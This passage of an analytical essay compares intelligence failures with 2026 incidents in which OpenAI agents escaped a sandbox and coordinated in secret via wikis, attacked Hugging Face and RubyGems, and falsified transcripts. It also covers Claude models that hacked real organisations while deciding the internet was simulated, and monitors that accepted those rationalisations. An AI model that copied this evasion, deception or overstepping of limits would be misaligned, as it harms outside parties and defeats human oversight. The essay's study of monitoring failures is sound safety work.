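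Critics wanted more independence. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

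In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no evidence that either analyst was lying. But an analyst that tends to accept innocent explanations can miss misconduct, so the report may understate how much the transcripts contain.

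### What Cotra had assumed

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about at the start. Her mistakes are informative because OpenAI had already announced the attack, so she knew that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. She also studied such risks for a living, but she still assumed ordinary explanations for much of what she had heard.

Cotra knew that more than one model was involved. She supposed that a few agents had got out separately, that one agent had launched several helpers, or that OpenAI had been running a test designed for groups. She had also read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other. She thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries an agent writes for itself when its working memory fills up, or that agents were occasionally coming across files others had left behind. She did not expect several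 message boards, with over a thousand agents working together on the main one.

These were good guesses given the information she had. Agents write summaries and leave files behind all the time, so her readings explained a news report about "notes" almost as well as the true one did. The OpenAI responders who saw the messages themselves in June did not have that excuse.

Cotra had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to generate them. The last two surprises were that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group, and that some went to great lengths to falsify their transcripts. She discovered the falsification only on the next-to-last day of the investigation.

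A monitor can accept that a threat exists and still underestimate it. Cotra initially put the probability that AI agents were responsible at close to 100%, but very little of that was on 1,200 agents cooperating. She wrote her list from memory after the event, so it may exaggerate how firmly she held each view. Still, a researcher has little to gain from inventing her own mistakes.

### Spam and a package flood

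OpenAI's agents had also been leaving traces on public websites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) reports that agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator removed the posts as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

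According to Nolan, roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The moderator's explanation was still sensible, because unwanted links on a wiki are nearly always spam and spammers can call themselves anything. Deleting the posts was the right response whoever had written them.

The true explanation came out in September because independent researchers wondered, after the Hugging Face attack, whether other AI agents were active on the internet. They asked an AI model what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. By then, the edits had been public for more than three months. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

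Three of the same researchers later re-examined a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May the security firm Mend.io flagged more than 120 malicious packages, and within a day the number had reached the tens of thousands, according to the firm's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts. At the time, The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was responsible.

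Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sets out the evidence that pointed to OpenAI:

- Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address.
- They fetched the same sort of files as the wiki agents had, using similar tricks.
- An AI model seemed to have written the code.

The names and the style of the code are weak evidence, because anyone can type "oai" and criminals write code with AI too. Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence. Many packages also collected public documents from British government websites, which fits poorly with theft. A thief has little reason to go to such trouble for documents that anyone can download, but an agent with restricted web access might have one. One agent had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler", which an analyst looking for criminals would take at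 face value. But the packages also tried to steal access keys, as a criminal's packages might.

The attribution remains less certain than for the wiki. Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* reports that RubyGems could not confirm it from its own evidence. The researchers counted just over 2,000 packages, far fewer than Mend.io, so their theory may not explain the whole flood. OpenAI replied that its agents' tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. A benign task would not rule out a harmful method, since nobody had told the agents in July to attack Hugging Face either. OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

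People outside OpenAI missed the agents in large part because they hadn't considered that agents might be responsible. The wiki's records were the same in September as in June, and the researchers identified the agents once they thought to look for them. The wiki finding is secure because OpenAI confirmed it, but anyone who searches old incidents for traces of OpenAI's agents will find some resemblances by chance, just as the hospital found suspicious incidents once it was searching Lucia de Berk's shifts.

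### Staff who already knew

Disbelief explains much less about OpenAI itself. Responders who had traced the messages on 27 June must have known that agents could send them. By 5 July, their colleagues also knew that somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The responders may still have believed that the agents would not attack another company, or that the repaired sandbox would contain them. OpenAI says its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time", which is consistent with both beliefs but does not show that any responder held either.

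OpenAI's account gives more direct evidence of other causes. Different people saw the signs in May, June and July, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages. OpenAI had also focused its automated monitoring of models' reasoning on its staff's coding agents, and monitored research runs less. It has since begun to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run, so the staff on call on 27 June apparently had no clear rules on either.

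The wiki researchers noticed that visitors with links to OpenAI had come to DseWiki shortly before the agents' activity abruptly stopped. They inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. Willison dates the main stop to 22 June. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about one unauthorised message board five days before the responders found another.

Reuters, as quoted by Willison, cited four unnamed people who said that colleagues at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to broaden the investigation. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the wiki incident. If the resistance happened, it would help explain why the wiki stayed secret until September, but not the decisions of June and early July, which came before the investigation the four people described.

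### Hindsight or poor security

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. Platformer reports that he wrote that if the incident had been posted as a story on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI's dangers, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose, the humans too blind and stupid". This points to a failure of security culture, in which people had warnings and handled them badly. But Mowshowitz added that readers would also have found the AIs' behaviour unrealistic. If he is right, even people who worry about AI would have thought such an attack unlikely.

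OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is a fair defence for the team that saw the messages in May. The team had seen one agent behave oddly at a company that runs models millions of times, and nobody had yet connected any incident outside OpenAI with its agents. OpenAI's chronology also includes only the alerts that turned out to matter, so an outsider cannot tell how unusual the port sweep looked without knowing how many other alerts the responders handled in June.

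The defence is much weaker for the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. By then OpenAI's staff had found an actual compromise and, ten days earlier, had seen agents coordinating in the same system. They could have weighed the risk of another escape without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Suppose they had put the chance of another escape within two weeks at 1 in 20, and had expected an escape to do 100 times as much harm as a two-week pause. The expected harm from restarting would then have been five times the harm from pausing. Different figures could justify a restart, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone made such a comparison.

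OpenAI's automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing, and the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the agents were communicating, so under this rule they should have paused the run if the alert had counted as serious enough. The rule applies even if the person on duty thinks a disaster is unlikely, because a real breach is enough to require a pause.

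It still depends on the monitors detecting the breach. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI studied this incident closely while improving its searches for such behaviour, so catching it again is an easy test. A harder test would have people who know nothing about the monitors' design invent new kinds of misconduct and hide them among ordinary runs, then measure how many the monitors report.

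## Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic also used hacking tests to measure its models' abilities, and some of these tests ran in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that these environments had no internet access, but the environments were connected. Anthropic's stored transcripts showed that since January, Claude models had occasionally used the connection to break into other organisations' computers.

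This belief that something could not happen concerned the environment rather than the models' skill. If a test has no internet connection, nobody needs to check whether a model is misusing one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic monitored its staff's coding agents, as OpenAI did, but generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Coverage was weakest for tests in other firms' environments.

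### Three incidents in a day and a fourth in August

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. They had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which staff thought Claude could have reached the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth case. In every case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access.

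| Model | Runs | What it did | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, then took control of an unrelated party's machine | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and altered user records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | July |
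| Unreleased research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised the company | July |

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 came across user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left there.

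In the January transcript, Opus 4.6 lost its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried seven more times. Anyone who read the transcript would have seen that the test had gone wrong, even without suspecting that the model was online.

The July search missed this run because Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic used the agent because it was in a hurry to disclose what it had found. Its staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the evaluator that had also sent people to study OpenAI's agents.

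### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

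The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that reached the second stage and one in 69 million of the total. If the second-stage reviewer had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, it would have raised about 920 false alarms alongside the seven real cases, and people would have had to check them all.

The first stage of the search looked for a trace that nearly any use of the internet would leave. It did not depend on what anyone thought the environments allowed, so it could detect a model that was online in a supposedly sealed test. The programs that group fake accounts similarly work before anyone has a suspect.

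Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small check on the scan. A scan that missed one such incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew by then what the incidents looked like, which may have made them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

These figures do not measure how often Claude misbehaves when it has the opportunity, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings that lacked a hacking task, an open connection or both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Some of these actions may have been milder than a break-in. Even so, a monitor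 that applied the rate of one in 69 million to the next hacking test with an open connection could be wrong by a factor of millions.

### Old evidence and a new belief

Anthropic's review was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the others roughly as they were, so that an observer can see that factor's effect. The transcripts of the first three incidents, the earliest from April, had not changed between the days they were stored and 24 July. OpenAI's announcement contained no information about Irregular's environments, and OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting a flaw, while Claude had only used a connection that somebody left open. But the announcement gave Anthropic a reason to think that a model in a sealed test might have got online, and within three days Anthropic had found three cases.

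Anthropic already had all the evidence it needed, whereas in several of the earlier cases the new belief came with new evidence. For example, the Vancouver police accepted that Pickton was a killer once they found the women's belongings on his farm.

The announcement made such an incident seem possible, but it also showed how damaging one could be, which gave Anthropic a stronger motive to assign staff to the search. The habit of checking only a sample of transcripts could also have led a monitor with no false beliefs to miss the incidents. If staff had read a random 1% of transcripts, they would have had a 93% chance of missing all seven runs.

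The experiment therefore shows that Anthropic missed the incidents because it had not searched thoroughly, and suggests that disbelief was one reason it had not. A company that doubted its sandboxes would probably have searched its transcripts for web addresses routinely, since a program can do that without understanding the text. Anthropic also says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review.

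Monitors who come to believe a capability is possible may still find no evidence of it when they search. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations that summer, and in August it reported no evidence so far that agents had hacked outsiders during them.

### Mythos 5 and the year 2026

Mythos 5 made a mistake similar to Anthropic's. It reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions, using credentials it found in the exercise. It had also found a document indicating that a user at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The model decided to publish a malicious package with that name and wait for the target to install it.

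The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to find money for a phone number, failed, and eventually used a disposable email service. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct, and because it did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine.

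A model learns from text gathered before its training ended, so it may assume that an earlier year is still the current one. In a later test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 argued that certificates on the real internet would carry 2025 dates because the year was really 2025. It treated the 2026 date it saw as proof that it was in a simulation. But in 2026 nearly every real system shows the year 2026, and a good simulation does too, so the date was very weak evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

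When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. The unreleased research model went further and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would explain any observation equally well, as deception could in Mrs Stewart's case. But unlike deception, a replica should have started out much less probable than its main rival, a mistake in somebody's network settings.

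The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. At one point, in about 1% of its reasoning steps, it considered that the machines might have nothing to do with the exercise, but it carried on. When Anthropic replayed the run and asked what the machines were, 79% of the answers described them as built for the exercise and 21% as belonging to a real organisation that was taking part. The machines actually belonged to an unrelated organisation, which none of the answers gave as the most likely explanation.

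Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. A model can still follow the instruction if it turns out to have access. Partners should also verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed.

### Mistake or excuse

A false belief may not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence. It reliably gave up that route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

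The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% when it did not. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. These results suggest that the simulation was partly an excuse for finishing the task. They are not conclusive, because the model's answers changed with the wording, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

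A model could do the same kind of damage without this belief. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

### What fresh readers saw

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed separate instances of the model the output of each action from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The gap was smaller for the research model. Fresh instances of it judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% during the original run, when it deliberated at length about whether the internet was real.

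The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic asked the fresh readers directly whether the output was real, while any comment on this from the original model was unprompted. Anthropic also does not report how often fresh readers would call simulated output real. If that rate were 70%, a verdict of "real" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, compared with about 4 if it were 20%.

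The fresh readers also did not know that Anthropic had ruled out internet access. The original model was right to consider that statement, but should have counted it only once, in its prior. Suppose the statement justified odds of 1 to 1,000 that the internet was real, and each output was twice as probable from a real system as from a simulated one. Ten independent outputs would have brought the odds to about even. If the model had instead concluded that the internet was simulated and therefore treated every output as equally probable either way, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1,000 however many outputs it saw.

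Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 it did so in about 15%, and when it published the package, in hardly any. The acknowledgments became rarer even as evidence accumulated that the internet was real.

This complicates the case for pooling evidence. The ten analysts in the hypothetical company went wrong because nobody combined their log entries, but Mythos 5 had the evidence together and still went wrong, because it interpreted each new piece according to the conclusion it had already reached. Pooling helps only if the monitor judges each piece's likelihood ratio separately from its current opinion of the answer. The CIA's trials with Bayes' rule and Green and colleagues' advice on classifying hospital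 deaths both aimed to keep these judgments separate.

Handing a case to someone new does not always produce a fresh judgment, because the handover can include the previous person's conclusion. During the long run, software twice replaced the older part of the model's working memory with a summary. After the first summary, acknowledgements of real-world impact fell to almost nothing. After the second, they jumped to about 40% and settled near 30%. The first summary may have kept the model's belief that it was in a simulation but dropped the reasons to doubt it. For the same reason, a security team's handover notes should record what people observed separately from what they concluded.

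Someone who reads each item in isolation can miss a problem that is visible only across several items. In the slow invoice fraud that Amouyal and colleagues simulated, each email looked normal, so a reader who saw one at a time would probably have cleared them all. A sensible procedure would use fresh readers to weigh the individual items and someone else to look for patterns across them.

### Monitors that believed the model

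Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One it checked was an offline monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event and looks for sabotage or unusual recklessness. Another was the "auto mode" classifier from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can block an agent's actions before they happen.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
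|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident |
| Offline, without the reasoning | Not reported | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged nothing |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 66% | Would have blocked 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity was allowed. The monitor had access to the same outputs that fresh readers mostly judged to be real. It gave too much weight to an explanation from the party it was supposed to check, as the SEC's examiners did when they accepted Madoff's account of his "gut feel".

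Hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Without the description, it was hard to tell from the transcript that anything had gone wrong. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

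Even the 1% flag rate might have been useful if Anthropic had added up the flags from each run. At that rate, a run of 1,881 actions would produce about 19 flags. Anthropic could judge whether 19 is suspicious by measuring how many flags a harmless hacking test of that length produces.

Anthropic says that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. They look for a model that is aggressively probing its sandbox or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then block the action, end the task and alert a person. Part of their advantage may be that their task is simpler, since a monitor can detect that a model has connected to an outside server without having to determine whether the model meant harm or thought the server was real. But Anthropic built these monitors in response to the July incidents, so catching the same incidents is an easy test, as it was for OpenAI.

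Even when a monitor flags a problem, a person still has to believe it. In a related check on training environments, automated monitors had flagged some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The second stage of the big scan also relied on Claude to read transcripts. It found the Mythos 5 run despite that run's reasoning, but it might have missed a fifth incident with more convincing reasoning.

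### A revised account of July

In its July report, Anthropic had made the same mistake as its offline monitor. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between the models' behaviour and their developers' intentions. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable.

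In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It instead attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It had since obtained other evidence from reruns, answers to follow-up questions and measurements of the models' internal activity.

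The revision also weakened an encouraging finding Anthropic had reported in July, that its newest model, the research model, stopped when it recognised that it was attacking a real company. When staff replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

The revision is more credible because Anthropic had little to gain from finding its models more at fault than it had first said. The July account has nevertheless persisted in the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gave the cause as a false statement about the environment that the model believed.

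The evidence still comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they based it solely on an internal company report from August.

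### A false tip in Philadelphia

The scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious as the four incidents, but Claude had also taken less serious actions that Anthropic did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

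One of the forms went to the police. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police call the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

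Disbelief explains this case less well than it explains the hacking incidents. Anthropic had deliberately given the model access to live websites, and nobody doubted that Claude could fill in a form. Somebody could have foreseen that a false entry would matter on some random web pages. The July search would not have found the tip because it covered only hacking tests, and the larger scan was designed to find something worse.

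The police treated the message as spam, much as the moderator of the German wiki had treated the agents' links. Spam was the most likely explanation for a baseless tip, and ignoring it did not harm the murder investigation. But the police could not trace the message to a test at Anthropic, so they could learn where it came from only when Anthropic found the run in its own records and told them.

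## What the cases share, and how much disbelief explains

Disbelief appears in nearly all the cases so far, but so do poor records, rivalry between offices and bad luck. The table compares the cases. Lucia de Berk's accusers made the opposite mistake, so her row gives what they found hard to believe and what corrected them.

| Case | What people doubted | Who held the pieces | Preferred explanation | What produced the link |
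|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | That Japan would strike Hawaii | Officials in Washington, commanders in Hawaii | An attack elsewhere | The actor's exposure: the attack |
| Enigma | That an enemy would make the effort to break it | The navy, the Abwehr, army cryptanalysts | Radar, direction finding, spies, captured keys | New evidence: the navy's own test in 1944, which showed only that a break was possible |
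| Hamas's plan | That Hamas could invade, or wanted to | Unit 8200, the Gaza Division, other commands | An aspiration and routine training | The actor's exposure: the attack |
| Madoff | That he would invent his trades | SEC offices in Boston, New York and Washington | Front-running | The actor's exposure: his confession |
| Vancouver | That there was a killer, without any bodies | The Vancouver police and the RCMP | The women had moved away | New evidence: belongings on Pickton's farm |
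| Shipman | Perhaps that a doctor would murder patients | Nobody had collected them | Age and illness | New evidence: a patient's forged will |
| ROME | That the team's own agent would do this | One team | Bad configuration or a break-in | Matching times in two sets of records |
| Hugging Face | That agents would attack without instructions | Several OpenAI teams and Hugging Face | A normal hacking test; a human attacker using AI | Shared identifiers: credentials and a hostname |
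| German wiki | That AI agents might be the authors | Anyone who read the wiki | Spam | A new belief, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic's tests | That a sealed test could be online | Anthropic | None, because nobody had asked | A new belief, after OpenAI's announcement |
| De Berk | That chance and biased counting could explain the incidents | The hospital and investigators | Murder | New statistical and medical evidence |

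Japan, Hamas and Madoff revealed what they were doing, so the people watching them never had to connect the evidence to the threat themselves. A new belief was enough to make people recheck old records in only two cases, the German wiki and Anthropic's transcripts. These are the best evidence in the table that disbelief can keep people from seeing a threat in records they already have.

### Fixed beliefs

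The political scientist Robert Jervis put beliefs at the centre of his explanation for two American intelligence failures. The CIA asked him to examine why its analysts had not foreseen the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, and he later reviewed the mistaken American estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* describes both reviews, drawing on James Wirtz, a former student of Jervis who worked on the second.

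The Iran analysts expected the Shah to crush any serious protest, so when he held back, they concluded that the protesters were weak. They had not appreciated how hard the Carter administration was pressing him not to use force. Under that pressure he might well have held back even if the protests were dangerous, so his restraint was poor evidence that he was safe.

In the Iraq case, a fixed belief led analysts to see a threat that did not exist. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors even though it did him great political harm, and the analysts thought no rational ruler would do that if he had nothing to hide. They then gave little weight to evidence that the weapons did not exist. Jervis's explanation therefore covers more than disbelief, and it applies to de Berk's accusers as well as Madoff's examiners.

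Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, likewise argued that analysts form mind-sets quickly and change them slowly. He recommended listing the competing hypotheses and looking for evidence that would rule each one out. The German navy could have used this method on its U-boat losses, because it had already considered codebreaking as an explanation. The method would have helped the wiki's moderator much less, since nobody had thought of AI agents as a possibility.

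One way to estimate how much disbelief mattered is to suppose that a senior person in each case had thought the threat 5% likely, with everything else unchanged. At the SEC, that person could have written to the organisation that held the share records. In the German navy, they could have assigned someone to attack Enigma years before Frowein, who needed only six months. Anthropic could have searched its transcripts for web addresses. But belief would have done little to expose Shipman in the 1980s, when nobody had death rates for individual doctors. It might not have changed OpenAI's decision of 27 June either, because the responders had already seen the agents' messages. Disbelief seems to do the most harm when an easy check would settle the question but nobody thinks it worth making.

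### Divided organisations

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies American intelligence, puts more weight on how agencies are organised and what they reward. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly blamed barriers between agencies for the failure to connect separate pieces of information, according to *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026). Wirtz adds that in the decade before the attacks, about a dozen panels and congressional reports had pointed out the gap between foreign intelligence and domestic law enforcement.

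The division of evidence among different people explains much of the delay at the SEC, where two offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other's examinations, and at OpenAI, where different people saw the signs in May, June and July. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had its transcripts all along and still missed the incidents for months.

V. in Israel, Rossmo in Vancouver and Markopolos in the Madoff case each put the evidence together, took their conclusions to people who could act, and got some kind of hearing. A more receptive audience would have helped them more than faster sharing of information.

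The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a manager who thinks a threat is absurd will not pay to combine the files that might reveal it.

The Cipher Brief's *why correct intelligence often fails* describes a different gap, between the people who give a warning and the people who can act on it. Often no single office has the authority to turn a warning into action. This fits OpenAI's responders, who apparently had no clear rule about who could stop a run. A monitor in that position can fully believe a warning and still not act on it.

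### Vague warnings and unavoidable failures

Erik Dahl, who compared foiled attacks with successful ones, argues that prevention needs warnings precise enough to act on and decision-makers willing to listen. A lack of precise warning explains Pearl Harbor well, since nobody in Washington had a report naming the place and the day. Israel knew the method of the attack but not the date. But Markopolos named the man, the probable crime and the banks' trading staff who could confirm whether the trades existed, and informants in British Columbia named both Pickton and his farm. Lack of precision can't explain those two failures. An unreceptive audience can, and disbelief is one reason people don't listen.

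Richard Betts has argued since the 1970s that some intelligence failures are inevitable, since the evidence is ambiguous and correcting one kind of error tends to cause another. The doctors' mortality charts support his argument, because lowering the threshold would help catch a murderer sooner but would also lead to more innocent people being accused.

This argument predicts some failures, so a list of failures is a poor test of it. It explains a single failure better than a long series. If each of the SEC's five examinations and investigations had an independent one-in-two chance of exposing Madoff, all five would fail only about once in 32 times. So either each had a much lower chance than one in two, or the same thing kept going wrong. In either case, asking an outsider to confirm the trades would have helped.

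### Reasons not to look, and signs that became normal

Some monitors had reasons to prefer not knowing. Maertens was head of naval communications when he reviewed their security. A supervisor in the SEC's New York office apparently feared a lawsuit if examiners contacted the funds that invested with Madoff. Unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had resisted a wider investigation, a claim OpenAI denied in part.

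Such motives are hard to tell from disbelief, because both lead people to skip a check. But someone who thinks the threat is impossible expects the check to find nothing and should not mind if somebody else makes it, while someone who fears the answer has a reason to obstruct others as well. By this test, most of the SEC's staff seem to have doubted that there was a fraud. They drafted letters to outside organisations, then dropped them for reasons of time and convenience.

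Monitors can also get used to signs that recur. Israeli analysts had seen SIM cards activated in Gaza before, and OpenAI's responders expected port sweeps in a hacking test. Worrying less about such a sign is reasonable if somebody found out what caused it on earlier occasions. Monitors can get used to a sign even when they fully accept that the threat is possible, so repetition is a separate cause from disbelief, though over the years it also produces disbelief.

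### Missing what is rare

Laboratory experiments can change only what one person expects, with no rival offices, no missing files and nobody who has a reason to hide anything. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

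Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 pictures of objects, and let half the participants correct their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
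| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people in the last column had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so they caught more than half of their mistakes. The remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant, though with ten people in the group, a modest effect could easily go undetected. The 2005 result is therefore a poor model of the work of an intelligence analyst, who spends hours or days on a report and can always revise it.

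A hospital study is harder to dismiss. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans in the clinic did. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

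The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so expectation was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. But Evans and colleagues point out that people would normally try harder when they believe the patients are real, which should have improved performance in the clinic.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of the healthy scans compared with 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance. If both sets of rates held for 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, radiologists reading as they did in the laboratory would find about five more cancers and call back about 700 more healthy women. So some reluctance to report a rare thing is sensible, and whether the radiologists were too reluctant in the clinic depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a false alarm.

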